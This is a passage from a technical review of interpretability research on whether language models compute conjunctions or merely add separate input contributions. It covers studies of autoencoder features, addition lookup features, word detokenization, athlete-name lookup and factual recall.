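An autoencoder can even create a feature for a conjunction that the model doesn't compute. Suppose the neurons represent "the" and "mathematics" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model simply adds them when "the" appears in mathematical text. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. If each direction has its own feature, the total strength for a mathematical "the" is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between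 them reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.4, so the penalty is lower. The autoencoder's own ReLU and biases can keep this feature at zero when only one of the two directions is present.

When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations, they got many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. This is some evidence that an autoencoder doesn't find meaningful token-in-context features in just any network that processes text. But the trained model could still represent a token and a topic separately and add them.

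The features' effects on the output don't settle the question either. If "the" promotes nouns in general and a machine learning context promotes words like "dataset" and "train", adding the two effects would be enough to favour "dataset". A better test would look for words that only the combination promotes. The feature for "the" in mathematics also doesn't strictly require "the", because it is weakly active on other words that can come before a noun, such as "special" and "this".

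### Addition

The addition features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are much clearer examples of conjunctions, because they could test every input. They plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They call this an operand plot.

The patterns below are for idealised features, which are active exactly when their condition is true.

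| Condition | Pattern in the operand plot | Active on how many of the 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| The second number is 59 | One straight line | 100 |
| The second number ends in 9 | Ten parallel lines | 1,000 |
| The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | A grid of isolated dots | 100 |
| The sum is between 90 and 94 | A diagonal band | 465 |
| The sum ends in 5 | Evenly spaced diagonal lines | 1,000 |

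When the model solves 36 + 59, some of the active features respond only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features because they work like an entry in an addition table, which gives 5 as the last digit of 6 + 9. An operand plot, which shows a feature's activity for each pair of numbers, shows these features as a grid of isolated dots. The plot includes every case in which only one of the conditions is true, and the features are inactive in those cases, as expected for an AND.

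When two numbers are added, a feature for numbers ending in 9 is active no matter what the other number is, so the interaction effect is zero. Features for an approximate sum depend on both numbers but don't need any particular pair, since 36 + 56 and 50 + 42 both give 92.

The lookup features are also necessary, in the sense that a unit with a single threshold can't detect a particular sum directly. Suppose the unit is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Each number adds a separate amount to the unit's input, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, as with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the unit also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

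An approximate sum has the same problem. A unit that is active on 92 + 0 and 0 + 92 must also be active on 0 + 0 or 92 + 92. The lookup features provide the intermediate step that the model needs. Some combine last digits, and others combine approximate sizes, such as a number near 30 and a number near 59. Features for a sum that ends in 5 then receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. A complete table of last digits would have 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter.

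Ameisen and colleagues also tested the lookup features by suppressing their inputs. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the lookup features for 6 + 9 became weaker and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6. Removing one input at a time can't distinguish an AND from a sum, so these results mainly show that the model uses the lookup features. The evidence that the features are conjunctive comes from the operand plots.

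The features belong to a transcoder, which may not divide up the computation in the same way as the model. Addition is also an unusual task, which is a more important limitation for judging how common conjunctions are. Knowing the last digit of only one of the numbers doesn't narrow down the last digit of the sum. But most words in a text give some information about the next word on their own, so models may need conjunctions much less when predicting text.

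### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 features per head at random, rather than choosing striking ones, and tried to describe each feature by rules about the text.

Under a skip-gram rule, a feature is active if one thing appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current token. For example, one first-layer feature follows the rule "If … then", with any words in between. This is a conjunction, which comes from multiplying queries and keys in the attention score. Most features need more than one rule, any of which is enough to predict that the feature is active, so the full description is an OR of many ANDs.

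Friedman and colleagues found that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, though the descriptions get worse in higher layers. A long list of rules can amount to a condition on one token, so this doesn't show that a majority of the features are conjunctive. If the rules for a feature combine "If" with nearly every word that could follow it, the feature just detects an earlier "If". In the example above, the attention score of "If" is 0.132 with "then" and 0.088 with "you", so the preference for "then" isn't absolute.

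The evaluation can't easily detect this problem. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the rules could distinguish the texts where a feature is most active from random texts where it is inactive. Random texts seldom contain an "If" without a "then", or a "then" without an "If". They acknowledge that their test is unlikely to include inputs that closely resemble the active cases but leave the feature inactive. Those inputs would show whether both parts of a rule are necessary.

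In an absence rule, other text suppresses the feature. One feature is active on "com" if "://" came earlier, as at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://", and since attention weights sum to 1, less information from "://" reaches "com". In the ideal case, the feature is active only with "://" and without "twitter", so the interaction effect between them is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. An absence rule is therefore as much of a problem for an additive account as an ordinary AND.

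According to the paper's abstract, absence rules occur in over a fourth of the features as early as the first layer. According to its introduction, over a third of the skip-gram features have at least one such distractor. In the main results, a majority do, and the share grows in higher layers.

These figures come from the weights, so they show how many features could be suppressed, not how often suppression happens. Among texts that match a feature's skip-gram pattern, only 5 to 25 percent also contain the distractor. The features were less active on texts with the distractor, and each copy of a distractor added to the start of a text lowered the activation further. Friedman and colleagues ran this last experiment only on the first layer.

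They also found a few counting rules. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. They don't estimate how common such rules are.

### How the choice of examples affects the results

Most of the clearest examples come from cases where researchers expected to find conjunctions. Gurnee and colleagues picked compound terms because the words mean something different together than they do separately, and Ameisen and colleagues studied addition because its structure makes features easy to analyse. These studies show that conjunctive units exist in trained models, but their success rate is weak evidence about a typical unit. Researchers could find a neuron for each of 21 compound terms even if such neurons were a tiny fraction of the total.

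Random sampling avoids this bias but can introduce another. Friedman and colleagues sampled only features that were active in at least 100 out of 50,000 short texts. A combination of inputs is never more common than its rarest part, and usually much less common, so a minimum like this removes more conjunctive features than single-token features.

Looking only at a unit's strongest activations can also give the wrong idea of what it does. When researchers ran the neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on German words starting with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages would conclude that the neuron detects a piece of a German word, and would miss the English phrases.

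Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activations. Even their feature for Arabic script, one of the clearest they found, is much less specific at low activations. Arabic text makes up 98 percent of the tokens where the activation is above 5, but only 25 percent of those where the feature is barely active. Weak activations are the most important ones to check for a supposed conjunction, because a response to one input alone would appear there.

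Test-set statistics can also mislead if the test set contains too few of the cases that matter. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95. But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. Random tokens from papers are rarely part of a heading, so the activations on headings barely affected the score.

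Even experienced researchers can mistake a conjunction for something else. Before they had the operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from ordinary passages of text, and they thought a lookup feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because every 6 + 9 problem has such a sum. The full set of addition problems showed that the feature was inactive on 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. Most features of language have no such complete set of inputs.

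A search for conjunctive units can miss combinations that have no unit of their own. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender, and for particular sports. They think a model would more naturally represent a living female soccer player with three such neurons than with one neuron for the combination. Later layers could then add up the three contributions without computing the conjunction.

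## Experiments on words and names split into several tokens

If conjunctions are common anywhere in a language model, they are most likely common in word recognition. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, often split a word into pieces whose meanings don't add up to the meaning of the whole. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "patrolling", whose meaning is unrelated to those of its tokens, "pat" and "rolling". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Names made of ordinary words pose the same problem, since the "Young" in "Neil Young" doesn't refer to age.

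Nearly every text contains words or names split into several tokens, and a model has to recognise them before it can do much else with them. If combining the tokens (detokenization) requires conjunctions, then models compute conjunctions constantly.

Showing that the representation of a word depends on each of its pieces doesn't rule out that the model just adds them up. The four-way comparison used for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also works for words. For example, the beginnings "be" and "ne" and the endings "st" and "ar" make four words: "best", "bear", "nest" and "near". If every piece made its own separate contribution, the representations would have to satisfy

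f(best) + f(near) = f(bear) + f(nest)

There is no reason for the meanings of these words to fit such an equation, so a model that represents all four correctly must do more than add. Few detokenization experiments include this comparison, so most of the evidence for an interaction is indirect.

### How Llama2-7B puts a split word together

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole (8,933 of them for Llama2-7B), so that they could compare each split word with the model's own representation of the unsplit word. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the residual stream for the unsplit word, in the second-to-last layer.

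Splits with higher canonicity tend to lead to the same prediction as the unsplit word. The most likely next token matched for 78 percent of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity and 24 percent in the lowest fifth. The model continues "ad" + "vanced" much as it continues "advanced", but some splits fail badly. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

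The main experiments use pairs of two-token splits that share one piece, where one split succeeds and the other fails. For example, "po" + "or" (0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48) share the last piece, while "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51) share the first. There are more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at the second piece from the successful run into the failed run, then measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. A score of 0 percent means no change, and 100 percent means the failed run now represents the successful word as well as the successful run did.

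When two splits differ only in the first piece, information about that difference can reach the second piece only through attention. Copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53 percent of the gap. Copying anything before layer 1 had no effect, and copying the attention output of later layers had little effect.

When the splits share the first piece, the layer 1 attention output at the second piece is almost the same in both runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying this attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, but copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53 percent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization has two stages, in which attention brings in information about the earlier piece and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

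Attention contributes only a weak signal. Three of the layer's heads carry most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053 (−0.01 for the other heads). The signal depends on the content these heads take from the first piece. Copying only their attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position, changed almost nothing. The layer 1 MLP contributes more of the word itself. Setting its output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP had a similar effect, but removing any MLP beyond layer 3 had almost none.

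### Dependence and interaction in these results

Both 53 percent results show dependence, but they don't establish interaction. If the MLP responded to each piece separately and added the two responses, copying the attention output would still replace the contribution of "err" with that of "po", and copying the MLP output would still replace the contribution of "od" with that of "lder". To find an interaction, we would have to check whether "po" contributes something different before "or" than before other endings.

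One control comes closer to this. Busigin and Pinter applied the same attention patch to pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. The earlier token therefore matters much more when the two tokens form one word. But the two conditions use different first and second tokens, so the comparison suggests an interaction without isolating it.

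The experiments do show a clear interaction effect between attention heads. Copying head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Copying all three closed 39 percent, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects. However, all three heads carry information about the same first piece, so the interaction is between parts of the model, not parts of the word.

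Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly as the factor went from 0 to 1, then declined. They take the absence of a step as evidence that the MLP doesn't retrieve a stored word in an all-or-nothing way. The smooth change doesn't count against a conjunction, though, because the scaling happens after the neurons have computed their activations. Halving the output of a perfect AND unit gives half the output, which doesn't reveal the unit's threshold. Varying the strength of the attention signal that goes into the MLP would be a better test.

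The high canonicity of the successful splits is the best argument for an interaction here. When "best", "bear", "nest" and "near" are each a single token, their representations start from four separate entries in the model's embedding table, so they need not satisfy the additive equation. In the paired experiments, the successful splits reach a similarity of about 0.95 to such single-token representations. A plain sum of pieces could hardly match them this closely for whole sets of words that share their beginnings and endings.

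Words with more than two tokens also show an interaction of the opposite sign. Their middle positions pass on information about the first token. In four-token words, disturbing both middle positions reduced canonicity by 1.4 times the sum of the reductions from disturbing each one alone. The joint reduction is larger because each position can partly make up for the loss of the other, so the interaction effect is negative, as in the OR unit.

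The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. For two-token words, the six models with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent the distance between tokens, closed 80 percent of the gap by layers 1 to 3. The five models with learned absolute positions did not do so until layers 5 to 10.

Finally, Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe on layer 2 of Llama2-7B to predict whether a split would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance.) These scores cover only the top and bottom fifths of splits, which leaves out the less clear cases. The probe doesn't test for an interaction between pieces either, because endings like the "d" of "advance" + "d" may often fail whatever precedes them, and a probe could learn this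 from the last piece alone. The test words weren't in the probe's training data, but their pieces may have been.

### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for an interaction in *From Tokens to Words*. They collected 10,000 English words that Llama2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces. Pieces that had ended a word, such as "ing", could still only end a nonword. The words and nonwords therefore contain roughly the same pieces in the same positions, so any score that adds up a separate contribution from each piece will have roughly the same average in both groups and can't separate them well.

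Kaplan and colleagues classified each item using the four training examples with the most similar Llama2-7B activations at the last token. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent in layer 13. This kind of classifier isn't linear, so it could detect some combinations of tokens by itself. But Busigin and Pinter found that most of the information about the first token of a two-token word arrives in layer 1, so the later rise in accuracy suggests that the model processes the tokens further after bringing their information together.

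A model could achieve this by noticing that some tokens often occur together, without recognising any particular word. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. In real words, these tokens also follow familiar ones, but accuracy reached only 61 percent. The large difference seems to appear only when the word is complete.

### Whole words that replace their pieces

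Kaplan and colleagues also tried to read the word itself from the activations. They took the vector at the last piece of a multi-token word, inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and counted how often Llama2-7B produced the complete word. The model did so for 64 percent of the words when the vector came from the best layers (5 to 7), and 77.4 percent of the words could be recovered from at least one layer. When they split words that are normally single tokens, the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases at layer 15.

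The model might repeat a word from a vector that stores each of the word's tokens separately, so the repetition test alone doesn't show a conjunction. However, Feucht and colleagues found that the individual tokens become harder to read from the word's last position as the model forms a representation of the word. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text to identify the token at each position and its neighbours from the residual stream. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers of both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Accuracy didn't fall this way at other positions, including the "Star" in "Star Wars". Multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern.

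If models only added the pieces together, we would not expect traces of the pieces to disappear just where a name or word is complete. Something has to remove or rewrite those traces, and it has to depend on the tokens forming a unit. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, but some of the information remains, because Kaplan and colleagues could get the model to spell out the word from the same position. The information is probably no longer in the form that the probes learned to decode, as we would expect if a representation of the word had replaced representations of its pieces.

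Feucht and colleagues compared the last tokens of names with other tokens, and studied only names that the model knows. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested for an interaction by comparing the same token, such as "Wars", after "Star" and after a word with which it doesn't form a name.

To test whether the MLPs are necessary, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in only about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. In a similar test on the capitals of countries with artificially split names, accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent, compared with 74 percent after random removals. These results again show that the model depends on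 the outputs, but not that the outputs compute a conjunction. The meaning of "eating" is fairly close to "eat" plus "ing", so such words may need a conjunction less than "patrolling" does.

### Which pieces attend to each other

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for pairs of tokens that interact in the attention scores of GPT-2's first layer, without running the model on any text. They split the attention score into six terms. One of them depends on the identities of both tokens:

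(e_i W e_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, W combines the head's query and key weights, and σ_i and σ_j come from the model's normalisation step. The other terms involve the tokens' positions or only the earlier token, so only this term represents an affinity between two particular tokens.

For the current token "iens", Kamoda and colleagues calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second highest, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens in the same head were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They also tested how well the term predicts which tokens precede which others in a large collection of web text. The average AUROC was 0.88 for head 7, but it varied greatly between heads and was as low as 0.29 for head 5.

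GPT-2's weights therefore contain many learned interactions between pieces of words and names, but it is less clear how much the model depends on them. Kamoda and colleagues found that the position terms also favour nearby tokens, regardless of what they are, so "iens" would attend to a "sap" directly before it even without the affinity. Busigin and Pinter could change the attention patterns in Llama2-7B with almost no effect, so that model must recognise particular words mostly elsewhere, probably in the MLPs.

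### From an athlete's name to a sport

The Google DeepMind study of athletes' names has the most direct measurements of interaction. Nanda and colleagues chose 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom Pythia 2.8B gives the correct sport a probability of more than 50 percent.

Google DeepMind's team simplified the model until only the steps that matter for this task remained. For two-token names, they could replace the first two layers with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Five MLP layers (2 to 6) then process this sum, and a linear readout gives the sport. The simplified model still gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

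This setting is convenient for studying conjunctions because the input to the five MLP layers is, by construction, a sum of separate contributions from the names. Any later interaction between the names must come from the MLPs. A linear probe on the sum alone predicted the sport correctly for 50 percent of new names, compared with 33 percent by chance, so the separate contributions carry some information about the sport but not nearly enough to identify it reliably.

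The gap between 50 and 86 percent doesn't by itself prove that the MLPs combine the names. A nonlinear layer could process each name separately, for example by learning that a rare surname belongs to a baseball player. Google DeepMind's team therefore made the four-way comparison directly. They averaged an MLP's outputs for two athletes, swapped the athletes' surnames, and averaged the outputs again. They then divided the distance between the two averages by the distance they got when they used arbitrary unknown names instead of the swapped ones. This ratio is 0 if the MLP is additive and about 1 if the swapped names give an average no closer to the original than arbitrary names do.

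| | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|
| MLP outputs, layers 2 to 6 | mostly 60–70% |
| MLPs with randomly shuffled weights | 20–40% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

The trained MLPs are much less additive than the shuffled ones, so nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the effect. The residual stream changes more slowly because it still contains the original sum of the names. By layer 6, the interaction between first name and surname makes up a large part of the representation.

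However, the team got about the same result when they swapped the first names and surnames of unknown people. The MLPs thus make names interact even when the person is unknown, so an additive description of these layers would be poor for those names too. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the interaction helps to identify an athlete.

### Why the lookup didn't reduce to AND neurons

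In the simplest explanation, individual neurons would compute the ANDs, and each neuron would be used for several athletes. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)". It would also be active on Tim Jordan, but these errors would average out because every athlete has a different set of neurons. Each neuron would read the name directly and add all the model's stored information about the athlete to the residual stream. Three predictions of this hypothesis were tested, and all three failed.

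Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers made the predictions considerably worse, especially cutting those from layer 2. This suggests that not all the neurons read the name directly, because if they did, the layers should not depend on each other's output. This result is the weakest of the three, because later layers might only have adapted to a fixed change that layer 2 makes to every name.

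The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan and removed the neurons one at a time. A neuron's effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between effects on the year of his NBA draft and on the year of an Olympics in which he played, perhaps because both answers are years.

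The third test used the non-linear excess, the team's measure of interaction in single neurons. They measured it before and after each neuron's activation function, the step that would turn a sum into an AND. If the excess increases, the neuron itself computes some of the AND. Any excess already present in the neuron's input must come from earlier neurons. They then weighted each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the attention head that reads the sport, and added up the results.

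For the median athlete, these increases accounted for about 23 percent of the total interaction effect on the readout. This is the part that neurons compute and pass straight to the readout, not the share of the lookup that is conjunctive, because the total is itself an interaction effect. Most of the rest seems to pass through several layers, with later neurons building on ANDs that earlier ones have started to compute. The team had to make many subjective choices in this analysis, such as how to treat neurons with a negative excess before the activation function, and warns against relying too much on the exact result.

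One neuron did have a recognisable role. It is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 89 percent, and removing it clearly worsens predictions for baseball players. But part of its effect comes from strengthening a baseball signal already in the residual stream, and it is also active on unrelated text, such as the "External" in "External Links". It is closer to an OR over many players than to an AND that detects one of them.

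The team then considered a two-step process in which the first MLPs would scramble every name into a representation unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname. Later MLPs could then look up the sport without confusing Michael Duncan with Michael Jordan. The results of the swapping test fit this idea, but information about the sport increases gradually from layer to layer instead of appearing after the scrambling is complete. The first MLPs also respond more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which wouldn't happen if they only scrambled names. The team thinks the idea is partly right but found no good way to confirm or refute this weaker version.

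Nanda and colleagues aren't surprised that they couldn't find a simpler description of the lookup. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each case, and nothing in training favours a tidy way of doing this. The data were also limited, with only 1,500 athletes to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a large table that turns names into representations, and studying how later layers use these representations. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and suggested other methods, such as transcoders.

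The number of clean AND neurons can therefore greatly understate how much conjunctive computation a model does. The athlete lookup is conjunctive as a whole, even though very few of its neurons are.

### How often text contains such words

Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues can be used to estimate how much text consists of multi-token words. They gave Llama2-7B new single tokens for multi-token words that it could already recognise. This reduced the number of tokens by 10.5 to 14.5 percent across English Wikipedia articles, biomedical abstracts and Arabic Wikipedia.

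Replacing a word of k tokens with one token saves k − 1 tokens, so the share of the original tokens that belonged to such words is the fraction saved multiplied by k/(k − 1). That share is 21 to 29 percent if the words all had two tokens, and 16 to 22 percent if they all had three, so probably around a fifth of the tokens belonged to such words.

This figure excludes names like "Michael Jordan" because each part is a separate word. It also excludes words that the model couldn't repeat from any layer, and rarer words in two of the three collections. On the other hand, Llama2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. Newer models often have much larger vocabularies (Llama 3's is four times the size) and split fewer words.

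The figure also includes words that may not need a conjunction. Feucht and colleagues show that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits 15 of the 46 words in a sentence about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, which is unusually full of musical terms. One of them is "fifths", which becomes "fifth" and "s". Adding a plural ending to the meaning of "fifth" might be enough to represent it, but adding the meanings of the pieces clearly wouldn't work for "stride", which becomes "st" and "ride".

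Feucht and colleagues tried to list the units that models treat as words by searching for sequences whose individual tokens can no longer be read at the last token. This method would have given a more direct count, but it found less than 2 percent of the multi-token words and names in the text. It also found sequences that are neither, so its output can't be used to estimate frequency.

Even "st" and "ride" don't always require a conjunction, because the context may identify the word before its last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already predict "Eiffel Tower". If the context and the complete name are each enough on their own, their interaction effect is negative, as for an OR.

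Llama2-7B's prediction accuracy in the vocabulary experiment is the closest thing to a measurement of how often this happens. Just before a multi-token word, the model's top prediction was the correct first piece in 32 percent of cases for English Wikipedia, 28 percent for biomedical abstracts and 41 percent for Arabic. This shows that the context has often narrowed the options before the model processes any part of the word. A correct first piece doesn't identify the word, since many words begin with "st", but the remaining pieces are probably easier to predict. In a substantial minority of cases, then, the model may not need the last piece to identify the word.

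## Experiments on facts that need a subject and a relation

To complete "The capital of Italy is", a language model needs both a subject, "Italy", and a relation, "capital". It could answer with anything connected to Italy if it had only the subject, or with any capital if it had only the relation. The question therefore has the form of a conjunction.

A model could answer a question about Italy's capital using conjunctive units, which would be active for "Italy" with "capital" but inactive for "Italy" with "currency" and for "France" with "capital". It could also collect evidence from the subject and the relation separately and add it up, without any unit that needs both. For simple facts, the experiments fit this second description surprisingly well.

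### How the answer reaches the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). The researchers used about 1,200 prompts per model and kept only those that the model completed correctly. The model predicts the answer at the last token, which can get information from earlier tokens only through attention. The researchers therefore blocked the last token's attention to either the subject or the other tokens, which express the relation, in several neighbouring layers at a time.

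Blocking the relation tokens reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the subject tokens reduced it by up to 60 percent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the last token seems to receive the relation first.

The model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream there into scores for words, the highest-scoring words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This information comes mostly from early MLP layers. Removing the MLP outputs of ten early layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent.

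In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, and tokens only receive information from earlier tokens. The model therefore looks up many facts about Beats Music before it processes the relation, so any conjunctions in this step can't be conjunctions of the subject and the relation.

Attention then brings the answer to the last token. In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer. Attention does more than copy the answer from the subject's position, where it ranked only about 1,000th on average. Geva and colleagues think attention uses the relation information at the last token to select the right attribute of the subject. If so, the conjunction takes place in attention, which can multiply information from two positions.

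The location of these steps varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models store facts more in attention.

Four of Geva and colleagues' blocking results for GPT-2 allow a direct comparison. The last token could read its own position in every case.

| What else the last token could read | Prompts in which attention extracted the answer |
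|---|---|
| Subject and relation | 68.2% |
| Subject only | 42.1% |
| Relation only | 30.2% |
| Neither | 32.9% |

The interaction effect is 68.2 − 42.1 − 30.2 + 32.9 = 28.8 percentage points, so the combination matters a lot. However, a prompt counts only if the right answer ranks first, and two contributions that simply add up could put it there.

### How a sum can pick out one answer

Suppose "Italy" adds 4 to the logits of "Rome" and "Colosseum", while "capital" adds 4 to the logit of every capital city.

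| Logit of | Neither input | "Italy" only | "capital" only | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. With both inputs, Rome's logit is 4 higher than those of Colosseum and Paris, which makes Rome e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as either. With only one input, Rome ties with other words. The model gives the highest probability to the one answer that fits both the subject and the relation, although no part of it has computed an AND.

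A lead of 55 to 1 over each rival isn't enough for a confident answer, because there are so many rivals. With 200 capitals in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Rome's probability would be about 5 percent. If each contribution is 8 instead of 4, Rome's probability rises to 93 percent, compared with 5 percent for "Italy" alone and 0.5 percent for "capital" alone. The interaction effect on the probability is then about 87 percentage points, even though the logits still add up exactly. In an experiment that measured only probabilities, this would look close to a perfect AND.

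### Heads for the subject and heads for the relation

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models recall facts this way. They wrote 106 prompts with ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "is in the country of", and studied mainly Pythia-2.8B. The residual stream is a sum and the final step from it to the logits is nearly linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer adds directly to any token's logit. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it reads from.

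They found four kinds of contribution. A head counts as a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much to its output as the relation tokens do, and as a relation head if the ratio is reversed.

| Component | What it promotes | Share of the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the relation | 24% |
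| Mixed heads | Both, often favouring the correct answer | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last token | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% |

These shares leave out several components that lower the answer's logit. They also aren't enough by themselves to establish that the computation is additive, because contributions to the residual stream always add up, even if an earlier conjunction determined what each head contributes.

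Better evidence comes from changing only the other input and checking whether a head's output changes. Subject heads often promote the same facts regardless of the relation. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote much the same list of sports for every athlete. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did about as well on average as before. For countries, one of their two measures fell slightly.

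The model's wrong answers also look like the result of adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", its top three tokens are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Each wrong answer fits only part of the prompt, since Albania is a country and Rome is where the Colosseum is.

Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each of the four groups separately, and predictions got worse for every relation they tested this way. Loss rose by between 11 percent, for relation heads on questions about nutrients, and 714 percent, for MLP layers on questions about universities. All four groups therefore matter, but the same removals would also raise the loss of a conjunctive model.

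Chughtai and colleagues use "additive" to mean that several different components each raise the right answer's logit and do better together than alone, which is a looser requirement than a zero interaction effect. They give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It starts at -1.5, adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, and adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The total is positive only if both conditions are true, so the decision is an AND even though the score is a sum. They suggest that models tend to learn such solutions because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than a deep one, and because slightly raising the logits of wrong answers does little harm if the right answer's logit is much higher.

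### What would reveal a real conjunction

A clearer test is the same four-way comparison that works for names and words, applied to a logit or to the activation of a unit inside the model. If the subject and the relation are additive, then

f(capital of Italy) + f(currency of France) = f(currency of Italy) + f(capital of France)

A unit that is active only for the capital of Italy would violate this equation. The equation could hold for most logits but fail for some units, or the reverse, so both are worth measuring.

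Some facts are impossible to get right with a sum. Suppose Anna was born in Vienna and died in Salzburg, while Karl was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna. Let d be the logit of "Vienna" minus the logit of "Salzburg". If the subject and the relation make separate contributions, then

d(Anna, born) + d(Karl, died) = d(Karl, born) + d(Anna, died)

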